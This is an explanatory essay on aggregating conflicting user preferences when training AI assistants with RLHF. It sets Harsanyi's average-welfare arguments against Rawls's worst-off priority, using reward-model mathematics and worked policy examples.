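# Should an AI assistant be trained for its worst-off users or for its users on average?

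## How one assistant comes to weigh conflicting preferences

An AI assistant is a language model that a company has trained to hold conversations and help with tasks. One assistant usually serves millions of people who want different things. Some want a quick answer while others want an explanation, and a frank opinion of a draft can please one writer and deeply hurt another. Developers shape an assistant's behaviour largely by asking people which of its replies they prefer, so they have to combine many people's preferences into one training target.

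The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a society should judge its arrangements by the average welfare of its members, while the philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that it should give priority to those who have least. A developer who writes a training objective faces a similar choice about an assistant's users, though it is not obvious how much of the older debate applies.

### From comparisons to a policy

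Training changes the assistant's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes in three steps. First, developers take a model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers, which gives a starting policy, π₀. Next, they draw pairs of replies to many prompts, ask people which reply in each pair they prefer, and use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores how much people would like a reply. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its replies score highly.

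Fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance that someone prefers reply y to reply z depends only on the difference between their scores r(y) and r(z):

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these predictions. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

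The last step does not simply chase the highest score, because the reward model is only an approximation and a policy that moved too far in pursuit of it could end up producing strange text. So developers add a KL limit, a penalty or cap on how far training may move the policy from its starting point. With a penalty, the task is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the first term is the expected score over prompts x and replies y, KL measures the distance between the two policies, and β sets the price of moving. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies the theory of voting and collective choice to this pipeline, give the ideal solution: training multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely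 to give a short or a thorough reply, and the reward model puts the short one ahead by a single point. With β at 1, the policy ends up short 73% of the time. With β at 0.25, it is short 98% of the time. A modest lead in the reward model can become something close to a fixed habit.

### Short replies against thorough ones

Reply length is a good example because people disagree about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had compared each pair of replies. Leaving aside ties and slight preferences, people disagreed about which reply was better in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then labelled samples of these disagreements by hand and found that length and level of detail were the most common cause, playing a part in roughly 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44%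 of the HelpSteer2 sample. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply gave 356 words of factors to consider, the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person, and preferring either one is not a mistake.

No single policy can give both sides what they want. Let p be the probability of a short reply, and suppose each user scores 1 for the kind of reply they like and 0 for the other. Users who like short replies then average p and the rest average 1 − p, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. If 60% of users like short replies, the average over all users is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when every reply is short (p = 1). The lower of the two sides' scores is highest when half the replies are short (p = ½).

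A reply of middling length may help. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two equal halves of a population rank three options in opposite orders. Each half scores its favourite 1, the middle option ½ and its least favourite 0, so the middle option leaves nobody at 0. But if a developer pools all the comparisons, every pair of options splits the population evenly, and a reward model fitted to the pooled data cannot distinguish the compromise from the extremes. Small random differences in the sample may then determine which option the model scores highest.

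*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that an assistant should learn what each user likes, because averaged training serves an "average user" who may not exist. So far this has proved difficult. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran assistants with four kinds of memory through 99 sessions with each of four simulated users, whose tastes the assistants had to infer from reactions. The three memory systems that retrieved past exchanges did no better than having no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but the assistants then applied preferences where they did not belong. Four users modelled on television characters represent the public poorly. Still, even a much better memory would hold no information about a new user, so someone has to decide how the assistant behaves by default.

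### What happens when nobody chooses a rule

Developers usually pool the comparisons and fit one reward model to them. Many first keep only the majority's choice for each pair of replies. Either way, the reward model tends not to reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed, even when training used every individual judgement.

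Chakraborty and colleagues tested how pooling preferences affects a minority. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to continue film reviews, using comparisons of which 80% came from a group that wanted positive sentiment and 20% from a group that wanted brevity. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored the wish for brevity. In a second experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences. The pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were of equal size, but only 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when the first group outnumbered the second ten to one. Because the groups were artificial and built to differ, we can infer little about the size of the effect among real users, though one would expect pooling to favor the majority.

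Ordinary training does not quite maximise average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the reward model, pooled Bradley–Terry fitting ranks replies by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The score reflects how often people prefer a reply but can miss how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60% of users like a short reply slightly more than a thorough one (satisfaction of 6 against 5), the other 40% like the thorough one far more (9 against 2), and everyone picks the reply they like better. The short reply wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though average satisfaction is 4.4 with the short reply and 6.6 with the thorough one.

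Pooling preferences is itself a rule for settling conflicts between them, though few developers would say they chose it. Zhong and colleagues propose learning each group's preferences first, then combining them by a rule that the developer states openly.

### Three criteria

To state such a rule, we divide users into preference groups, where the developer treats the members of each group as having similar preferences over replies. Let wᵢ be the share of users in group i, and let sᵢ(π) be the group's score under policy π, meaning its expected satisfaction over incoming prompts and the policy's replies. For now, we assume these scores are known, although whether comparison data can supply them is a separate and difficult question.

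The average criterion, also called utilitarian, is to choose the policy that maximises

w₁s₁(π) + w₂s₂(π) + … + wₙsₙ(π)

Each group's weight is its share of users, so every user counts equally. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets this out as a training objective for assistants that replaces the pooled reward with users' expected satisfaction and keeps the usual KL penalty.

Maximin is to choose the policy that maximises

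min(s₁(π), s₂(π), …, sₙ(π))

that is, the policy under which the lowest group score is highest. Chakraborty and colleagues use this as their objective, again with a KL penalty. Shares do not appear in the formula: a group of 1% that scores lowest decides the matter as fully as a group of 40% would.

Leximin is maximin with a way of breaking ties. Put each policy's group scores in ascending order, s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎, and go along the two lists until they differ. Policy π beats policy π′ if

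s₍ₖ₎(π) > s₍ₖ₎(π′) at the first position k where the lists differ.

Maximin and leximin are worst-off-group criteria, meaning they give the lowest-scoring group absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that Rawls, who is often credited with maximin, applied the idea to what he called primary goods, such as basic liberties, and not to how satisfied people are.

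One more notion is useful, because it involves no trade between groups. Policy π is a Pareto improvement on policy π′ if

sᵢ(π) ≥ sᵢ(π′) for every group i, and sᵢ(π) > sᵢ(π′) for at least one.

Somebody gains and nobody loses.

The criteria require different comparisons between groups. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, note that adding up satisfaction makes sense only if a point means the same amount for everyone, so that one group's gain can be compared with another's loss (unit comparability). Leximin makes sense only if one can say that one group is better off than another (level comparability). The economist Amartya Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, wrote that the Rawlsian rule leaves out the size of gains and losses in welfare, while the utilitarian rule leaves out welfare levels.

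### Four policies

Suppose an assistant's users fall into three preference groups of 70%, 20% and 10%, and training could produce any of four policies, all within the KL limit. Scores are out of 10.

| Policy | Group 1 (70%) | Group 2 (20%) | Group 3 (10%) | Average over users | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 2 | 7.7 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
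| D | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

A could be a policy of mostly short replies, which suits the majority very well but exasperates a tenth of users. B would then suit the majority somewhat less well.

A has the highest average of the four, 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.7, so it is the best option under the average criterion. Moving from A to B would give Group 3 two points and take two from Group 1, but because Group 1 is seven times as large, the average would fall by 1.2. Zhong and colleagues instead give every party equal weight regardless of size, which would make A and B tie, since 9 + 6 + 2 and 7 + 6 + 4 both equal 17.

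An average can hide differences between groups. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a case in which one group chooses an answer 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model meant to imitate them swaps the two rates, yet its overall rate of 50% is exactly right. Similarly, the 7.7 in the table correctly summarizes policy A but doesn't show the 2.

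If A, B and C are the only options, maximin compares their lowest scores, which are 2, 4 and 4, so A drops out and B ties with C. The tie is odd because B is a Pareto improvement on C, with Groups 1 and 2 doing better and Group 3 doing no worse. In ascending order, B's scores are 4, 6, 7 and C's are 4, 4, 4. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest scores, and picks B because 6 is higher than 4.

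The next option added, D, gives everyone a tenth of a point more than C, so it is a Pareto improvement on C. Its lowest score is also a tenth of a point higher than B's, so both maximin and leximin pick D. Leximin does so even though Group 1 scores 2.9 points lower than under B and Group 2 scores 1.9 points lower, because it compares the second-lowest scores only when the lowest are equal. The average criterion still picks A.

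Blending the policies would not change these results. Training could in principle produce an assistant that behaves like B half the time and like D the other half, but no blend averages more than 7.7 or gives Group 3 more than 4.1.

The options in real cases may differ less sharply. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an early system in which a reward model predicted how much each member of a group would like a given text. The system chose among candidate texts by the mean, the minimum or the product of the members' predicted scores. When the researchers tried these rules on people, the choice of rule did not have the predicted effect on the group's welfare. One possible reason is that the candidates were too alike for the rule to matter, since the rules select different options only when the options differ in the way that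 A, B and D do.

### What the choice settles

Given the groups, their scores and the available policies, the question is which objective the developer should train on, not which group is right. If Group 3 scores A at 2 because A will not endorse a false medical claim, the 2 accurately records the group's dissatisfaction but isn't evidence that the claim is true. None of the three formulas includes a term for truth or for whether a preference deserves to be satisfied, so a developer who cares about those things has to account for them separately.

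The question is also narrower than much of the research on disagreement among users. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three other aims a developer might have: to cover the range of views people hold, to follow a particular perspective on request, or to give each answer as often as a population does. An assistant could achieve any of these and still leave a group unhappy with its replies. Wu and Bodhwani also insist that whose preferences count is a separate question from what the model should do about disagreement. In the table, the first question is already settled, since the three groups and their shares are fixed. If Group 1 were split in two, one part might turn out to score 1 under A, which the group's overall score of 9 had hidden.

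## The case for the average: Harsanyi's argument

Harsanyi based his case for the average on how people choose when they don't know what they will get. He asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anybody. He also argued that any society whose choices meet a few conditions of rationality must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### An equal chance of being anyone

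Suppose someone has to choose an assistant's policy before learning which of its users they will be. In 1953 Harsanyi proposed that a moral judgement is the preference a person would have in this position if they thought they were equally likely to be any member of society. They would also take on that member's tastes, so a chooser who dislikes short replies would like them if they turned out to be a user who does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call the condition about tastes the Principle of Acceptance and note that Harsanyi only spelled it out in later work.

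The chooser faces a gamble, so Harsanyi applied expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. If a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, we can assign each outcome a utility such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. These utilities come from the person's own choices. On a scale from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best, a user who is indifferent between getting a middling reply for certain and a 50-50 gamble between the best and the worst gives the middling reply a utility of 0.5. A user who would take the gamble only if the chance of the best reply were at least 90% gives the middling reply 0.9.

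With n users, and utility uᵢ(π) for user i under policy π, the chooser's expected utility is

(1/n)u₁(π) + (1/n)u₂(π) + … + (1/n)uₙ(π)

which is the average. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, gives this derivation and points out that William Vickrey had published the idea in 1945, in a paper whose relevance to ethics nearly everyone missed.

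If everyone in a preference group has the same utility, their 1/n chances add up to the group's share, and the formula becomes the average criterion. In the example of the four policies described earlier, the chooser has a 70% chance of landing in Group 1, 20% in Group 2 and 10% in Group 3. Policy A's expected score is 7.7 and B's is 6.5, so a rational chooser picks A, provided the scores in the table are utilities of the kind just described.

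### The aggregation theorem

The second argument does without the imagined chooser. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, made three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So do the preferences by which society ranks gambles.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

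The axioms require a complete and consistent ranking that also satisfies independence and continuity. Independence means that if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and some third option is better than a gamble between Y and that same option at the same odds. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when it is low enough.

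From these assumptions it follows that social welfare W is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Harsanyi defines each weight aᵢ as the value W takes when person i has a utility of 1 and everyone else has 0 (Bench-Capon, 2018).

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Take two people, Ann and Bob, each with a utility scale from 0 to 1, and write W(a, b) for the social value of an outcome that gives Ann a and Bob b. Set W(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

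- Heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

Ann has a half chance of a and a half chance of 0 in both, and Bob likewise has the same prospects in both. Both are indifferent, so society is too, and the expected social values must be equal:

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

Since W(0, 0) is 0, W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). Next, Ann is by definition indifferent between a utility of a for certain and a chance a of getting 1 (otherwise 0). If Bob stays at 0 throughout, he doesn't care either, so W(a, 0) = a·W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives W(0, b) = b·W(0, 1). Put together,

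W(a, b) = a·W(1, 0) + b·W(0, 1)

which is a sum of the two utilities with fixed weights.

The proof assumes that any utility for Ann can occur alongside any utility for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Michael Resnik with noticing, in 1983, that Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it. Other proofs don't need it, but without it the weights are no longer unique. This matters for an assistant because its users share one policy. Suppose Ann likes short replies, and a policy gives her utility p and Bob utility 1 − p. Then W = a₁p + a₂(1 − p), and adding the same amount to both weights doesn't change which p is best. A developer's choices would show whether Ann counts for more than Bob, but not how much more.

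The theorem also doesn't make the weights equal. Under the third assumption as stated, they need not be positive. A stronger version makes them positive by requiring society to prefer a gamble that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Equal weights require a further assumption, that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse, and this makes sense only if we can compare their levels. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but concedes this one. Harsanyi thought he needed no extra ethical postulate. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a forum post, quotes his reason, that an equal chance of being anyone already yields the arithmetical mean. The equal weights therefore come from the first argument.

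The stronger version of the third assumption has its own problem. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs do not. If every user prefers a reply because they all wrongly think it is accurate, the assumption still requires the developer to prefer it. The assumption seems much safer for length and tone than for medical advice.

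### The job in Chicago

Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing which member of society they would be, in what he called the original position. He concluded that they would use maximin. In a 1975 critique, Harsanyi called maximin a highly irrational rule for choice under uncertainty. In his example, someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, they would have to fly there, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. The worst outcome of going is death, which is worse than a dull job, so under maximin they should stay, however safe the flight.

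Harsanyi argued that maximin makes people act as if the worst case were certain, or nearly certain. Of the four policies, maximin prefers D, where everyone scores 4.1, to B, where the groups score 7, 6 and 4. Someone who maximises expected utility would agree only if they put their chance of landing in Group 3 above 96% (keeping Groups 1 and 2 in their actual proportions), when the true figure is 10%. Harsanyi also gave cases from medicine and education in which a small gain for the worst off means a large loss for other people.

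Rawls thought the caution of maximin was reasonable in the original position because of that position's special features, one of which is that the people in it have no probabilities to work with. He did not recommend maximin for ordinary choices such as booking a flight.

### Whether the chooser has any probabilities

Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people don't know who they are, and Rawls held that they know nothing about likelihoods either. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, quotes him as concluding that they "have no basis for probability calculations". Expected utility can't be calculated without probabilities, whereas maximin needs only the outcomes. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, treats the dispute as one between two old rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. Harsanyi follows Laplace, who held that we should treat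 cases as equally likely when we have no information to tell them apart, and Rawls follows the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed maximin.

Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because even people who refuse to name a probability make choices that commit them to a view of how likely something is. Suppose someone must choose between two bets, one that pays a prize if some event happens and one that pays the same prize if it doesn't. If they take the first, they act as though the event is at least 50% likely, if they take the second, they act as though it is at most 50% likely, and if they don't mind which they get, they treat it as a 50% chance.

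People's choices don't always reveal a probability. Peres discusses an experiment in which urn A holds 51 red balls and 49 white, and urn B holds 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people pick A when a red ball wins money, and many of them still pick A when a white ball wins instead. The first choice makes sense only if they think more than 49% of the balls in B are white, and the second only if they think fewer than 49% are, so no single probability fits both. People often stay attracted to urn A even after someone points out the inconsistency. Harsanyi could call them irrational, but he could no longer argue that every choice reveals a probability.

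His better reply, made in a footnote, is a moral one. As Chung reports, Harsanyi held that morality may require the equal chances because they count everyone's interests equally from the outset. On this reading, 1/n is a moral requirement rather than an estimate, so a lack of evidence is no objection to it. But equal weight for each person is then a premise of the argument. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that the dispute over probabilities was always one between moral ideals, and that decision theory cannot settle it.

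Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement instead to the continuity axiom, which leximin violates. For example, leximin ranks policy D above B, and B above C, where everyone scores 4. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of D and otherwise C gives every group an expected score slightly above 4. The lowest score under B is exactly 4, so leximin prefers the gamble to B. Continuity requires that B be preferred to the gamble once the chance of D is small enough.

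One might reject continuity for things too important to risk for any chance of a benefit. Rawls thought basic liberties were like this, at least in a reasonably wealthy society. As Arrow describes his view, no amount of material goods makes up for a loss of liberty. The length of a reply doesn't seem that important, but replies to someone in a medical emergency might be.

### Risk attitudes and welfare

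Rawls also objected that utilities derived from gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk, which should have no bearing on justice. On this view, a user should not count for more or less because of how they feel about gambling. Harsanyi answered that the utilities matter because they show how important an outcome is to someone. He argued that people take large risks mainly for things they badly want.

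Arrow thought that Rawls had misread the theory. Rawls had written that average utilitarianism assumes indifference to risk, but a cautious person's caution is already part of their utility function, so averaging utilities doesn't ignore it. Arrow then showed that maximin is a limiting case of the average. Take scores s that rank outcomes without regard to risk, and suppose that people's utilities are −s^(−a), where a larger a means more aversion to risk. With group shares included, averaging these utilities ranks policies in the same way as

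(w₁s₁^(−a) + w₂s₂^(−a) + … + wₙsₙ^(−a))^(−1/a)

and as a grows without limit, this approaches the lowest score.

At a = 1, policy B already beats A by 6.3 to 6.2, but D does not overtake B until a passes 93. Someone that cautious would rather have 4.1 for certain than toss a coin for 4 or 10. The exact figure depends on where the scale has its zero, but moderate caution leads to B, and only extreme caution leads to D.

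People who accept the veil can still reach a view between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Chung describes a proposal by the philosopher Lara Buchak, who keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but lets the chooser give worse outcomes extra weight beyond what the utilities already reflect. This gives more weight to people who are relatively badly off while still counting everyone. H. Orri Stefánsson reaches a different intermediate view by assuming that the chooser dislikes unknown odds, and suggests that the veil argument may be too sensitive to its set-up to settle the matter.

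Sen's more basic doubt was whether the utilities in Harsanyi's theorems measure welfare at all. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes his complaint that the result "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Then two people at 5 each have a higher total utility (4.5) than one person at 10 and another at 0 (3.2), although total well-being is the same. Harsanyi's assumptions hold, but society isn't maximising total well-being. The economist John Weymark added that even the linear form is a matter of convention. If we replace every utility with its cube, the numbers still describe the same preferences, but social welfare is no longer their sum.

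One could close the gap by assuming that people ought to be neutral about risks to their well-being, so that a sure 5 is exactly as good for someone as a coin toss between 10 and 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this assumption would complete Harsanyi's case, but few people find it plausible at first sight. Harsanyi had little patience with the whole objection. In a passage Greaves quotes, he accused Sen of wanting to rank policies by a sum of utilities while refusing to call them welfare, an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves argues that his impatience was justified because, before anyone had a theory of gambles, it had no definite meaning to say that one gain in well-being was twice another, much as "twice the size" could refer to a box's height or its volume. On this view, Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make such comparisons precise, and there was no earlier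 scale that he could have misrepresented.

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen on his own terms. They start with a utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Moving one unit of welfare from Ann to Bob leaves total welfare unchanged, so the weighted utility Ann loses must equal the weighted utility Bob gains, however much welfare each had to begin with. That is possible only if a unit of welfare always adds the same amount to a person's utility, so utility cannot be, for example, the square root of welfare. Anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

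Fleurbaey and Mongin's main result also requires that people's welfare levels can vary independently. For goods that everybody shares, such as an assistant's policy, this means no two people can have the same preferences. Groups with different preferences may meet this requirement, but the pure conflict between users who want short replies and users who want thorough ones does not, because one side's score is always 1 minus the other's. Fleurbaey and Mongin also prove a version with a weaker requirement.

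A further gap is that an assistant's reward model gets its scores from how often people choose one reply over another, not from how they choose between gambles. Training still maximises the expected score, as if those scores were utilities of Harsanyi's kind. A developer who wants to rely on his argument could ask users about gambles directly, for instance whether they would prefer a decent answer every time or a 75% chance of an excellent answer and a 25% chance of a useless one.

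### A fair chance for both sides

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticized the theorem's second assumption, that social preferences obey the axioms. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good. The independence axiom implies that tossing a coin for it is just as good as handing it to one of them. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives both patients a chance. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Sen developed the criticism further.

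Harsanyi replied that the independence axiom applies to social decisions just as it does to private ones. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give a powerful AI, similarly argues that if a feeling that equality matters conflicts with the axioms, we should give up the feeling because it is less trustworthy. But much of the support for the axioms comes from how well they fit our judgements about cases, and many people's judgements about the kidney case conflict with them.

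A policy assigns probabilities to replies, so the coin toss can be built into it. If half the users want short replies and half want thorough ones, a policy that is always short gives the two sides scores of 1 and 0, while an even mix gives both 0.5. Both policies average 0.5, so the average criterion ranks them equally. Diamond would prefer the mix, and maximin also ranks it higher. With the earlier 60–40 split, the mix would lower the average.

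The kidney comparison doesn't hold for people who use the assistant often. One patient goes without a kidney however the coin lands, but over a thousand prompts each user would get about five hundred replies of the kind they like. So mixing changes what people end up with, not just their chances. It might also annoy both sides if they can't predict which kind of reply they will get. Diamond's point applies most directly to someone who asks one important question and never comes back.

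Ordinary training leaves some randomness in the policy anyway. In the earlier example with β at 1, the policy gave short replies 73% of the time. The other 27% is a by-product of the KL penalty, so it would be a fair share only by coincidence.

### When the shares are known

Unlike the people behind Rawls's veil, a developer can estimate how many users belong to each group by surveying them or sorting a sample of conversations. A rough estimate is enough. B takes from each member of Group 1 exactly what it gives each member of Group 3, so A does better than B on average whenever Group 1 is the larger of the two. A developer who knows the rough shares is closer to drawing from the urn with 51 red balls than from the one with unknown contents. Rawls's objection that there are no probabilities to use is therefore much weaker here, as is any case for caution based on a dislike of unknown odds.

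A follower of Rawls could accept the survey and still object. On Moehler's account, Rawls kept probabilities out of the original position for moral reasons, to protect the separateness of persons, and better data would not change those reasons. Harsanyi takes the opposite view in a footnote, where he gives each person's interests the same weight, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Zhong and colleagues' rule weights groups equally, so one member of Group 3 would count as much as seven members of Group 1.

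A developer who accepts Harsanyi's argument must still decide whether to average over users or over prompts. Suppose each member of Group 3 sends eight times as many prompts as anyone else. Group 3 then sends more prompts than Group 1, so averaging over prompts favours B, although averaging over users still favours A. Harsanyi's assumption that one has an equal chance of being anyone supports averaging over users, but a developer who averages over its logs will be counting prompts.

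## The case for the worst off: Rawls's argument and the equity axiom

Harsanyi aimed much of his criticism at maximin's extreme caution, but caution is only part of Rawls's case. Rawls also argued that people who live under shared rules owe one another a justification for inequality. Economists later derived leximin from assumptions about fairness that involve no gamble.

### The difference principle

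In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) proposes two principles for a society's main institutions. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties and takes priority over the second. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance of reaching the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged. This last requirement is called the difference principle.

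Rawls's example is the gap between people born into a class of entrepreneurs and people born into a class of unskilled workers. He argues that the gap is justified only if narrowing it would leave the workers worse off, perhaps because the prospect of high rewards encourages entrepreneurs to do things that also raise workers' incomes. Rawls doesn't try to settle whether high rewards have this effect.

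Applying the principle requires knowing who is worst off and what would help them, but not how much anyone else gains or loses. Rawls also states a leximin version, but he doubts that breaking ties would matter in practice, because when a change greatly benefits better-off people, there is usually some way to help the worst off as well. Finding such a way seems less likely for an assistant. In the example of the four policies, moving from C to B gives Group 1 three points and Group 2 two points, while Group 3 stays at 4. A government could tax those who gain and pay the others, but a developer can't transfer satisfaction between groups except by changing the replies.

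### When caution is reasonable

Rawls explains the maximin rule with a choice between three decisions whose results depend on the circumstances. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin picks the third decision, because its worst result is a gain of $500, while the other two could lead to a loss. If the circumstances were equally likely, the third decision would also have the highest expected gain, at $633 against $433 for each of the others. But if the third circumstance were more than 50% likely, and the other two equally likely, the second decision would have the highest expected gain. Someone who knew these probabilities might reasonably depart from maximin.

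Drawing on the economist William Fellner, Rawls named three conditions that make the rule plausible:

1. The chooser has little or no basis for estimating how likely the circumstances are.
2. The chooser cares very little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could turn out in ways that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought that the original position met all three conditions to a high degree. People there have no probabilities to work with. His two principles would secure their liberties and a satisfactory standard of living, so they would have little reason to gamble for more. Other principles might permit serious losses of liberty for some people if others gained enough.

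The conditions fit an assistant less well. The first fails because a developer can estimate how many users are in each group. The second is hard to meet when the scores measure satisfaction. Someone might care little about money beyond a decent income, but a satisfaction scale would be wrong if they cared little about moving from 4.1 to 7 on it. Whether the third holds depends on the reply. People can put up with a reply that is too long, but not with one that persuades them to stop taking a medicine they need.

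Rae (1975), in *Maximin Justice and an Alternative Principle of General Advantage*, adds that the conditions support maximin only if the line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes is in the right place. If scores of 3 or more are acceptable, B and D both avoid unacceptable outcomes, so the third condition gives no reason to prefer D. If only scores of 5 or more are acceptable, neither policy guarantees an acceptable outcome. The conditions favour D over B only if the line falls between 4 and 4.1.

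Rawls had another objection to Harsanyi's chooser, who takes on the tastes of whichever person they turn out to be. The chooser's expected utility combines the value of many lives, each judged by the aims of the person living it, so the chooser has no single set of aims to judge by. Rawls thought that people in the original position should have fundamental interests of their own to protect, even though they don't know exactly what these are. The objection is weak for reply length, since few people would mind becoming someone who prefers long replies. It is stronger when an assistant discusses religion, because a believer may object to losing their faith even if they would be satisfied afterwards.

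### Two meanings of maximin

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, wrote that maximin as a criterion of equity and maximin as a rule for uncertain choice are "two very different things". The rule is for a single chooser who doesn't know what will happen, while the criterion is for judging how an arrangement treats different people. Rawls aimed to defend the criterion with reasons that did not depend on the rule.

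The distinction weakens Harsanyi's example of the job in Chicago. The person who risks a plane crash is also the one who would enjoy the better job, whereas when a developer chooses policy A over B, Group 1 benefits and Group 3 is worse off. One can think the traveller should take the flight and still think the developer owes Group 3 a justification.

Rawls cannot answer all of Harsanyi's objections by setting the rule aside. Harsanyi's medical and educational cases, in which a small gain for the worst off requires a large loss for others, count directly against the criterion of equity. His aggregation theorem doesn't involve an imagined chooser, so setting the rule aside doesn't answer it either. Rawls needs positive reasons for the criterion.

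### Reciprocity, publicity and the strains of commitment

One reason is reciprocity. Rawls starts from equal shares and asks what would justify unequal ones to the people who end up with least. Under the difference principle, the better off can answer that reducing their advantages would not help those below them. Under the average criterion, they can answer only that other people gained more than the worst off lost. Rawls found it incredible that citizens should accept lower prospects throughout their lives for that reason.

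The force of this argument depends on how much the people it covers cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls based economic justice on social cooperation and the reciprocity it involves. Users of an assistant cooperate much less than citizens do. Some pay subscriptions, and some provide the comparisons that developers use in training, but most have no dealings with one another. Users who provided comparisons may have roughly the kind of complaint Rawls had in mind, though a weaker one, if the assistant then serves them badly.

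Rawls also required principles of justice to be public, so that everyone knows them and can see whether institutions follow them. He expected people to support arrangements that visibly advance their own good. Under the average criterion, the least favoured would have to identify with other people's gains, which is difficult, and they might come to doubt that their own aims matter. A utilitarian can reply that resentment and lost self-respect lower satisfaction, so the average already includes them. Rawls answered that one must then also include the effects of announcing the average criterion. If average satisfaction would be higher in a society that publicly followed his principles, a society that followed them for this reason would have adopted his principles, not utilitarianism.

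The argument about publicity applies to a developer who publishes its training objective. Ratings of individual replies don't measure how users would feel if they learned that the developer had knowingly left them with a score of 2. Even a developer who cares only about average satisfaction would have to find out separately how they would feel.

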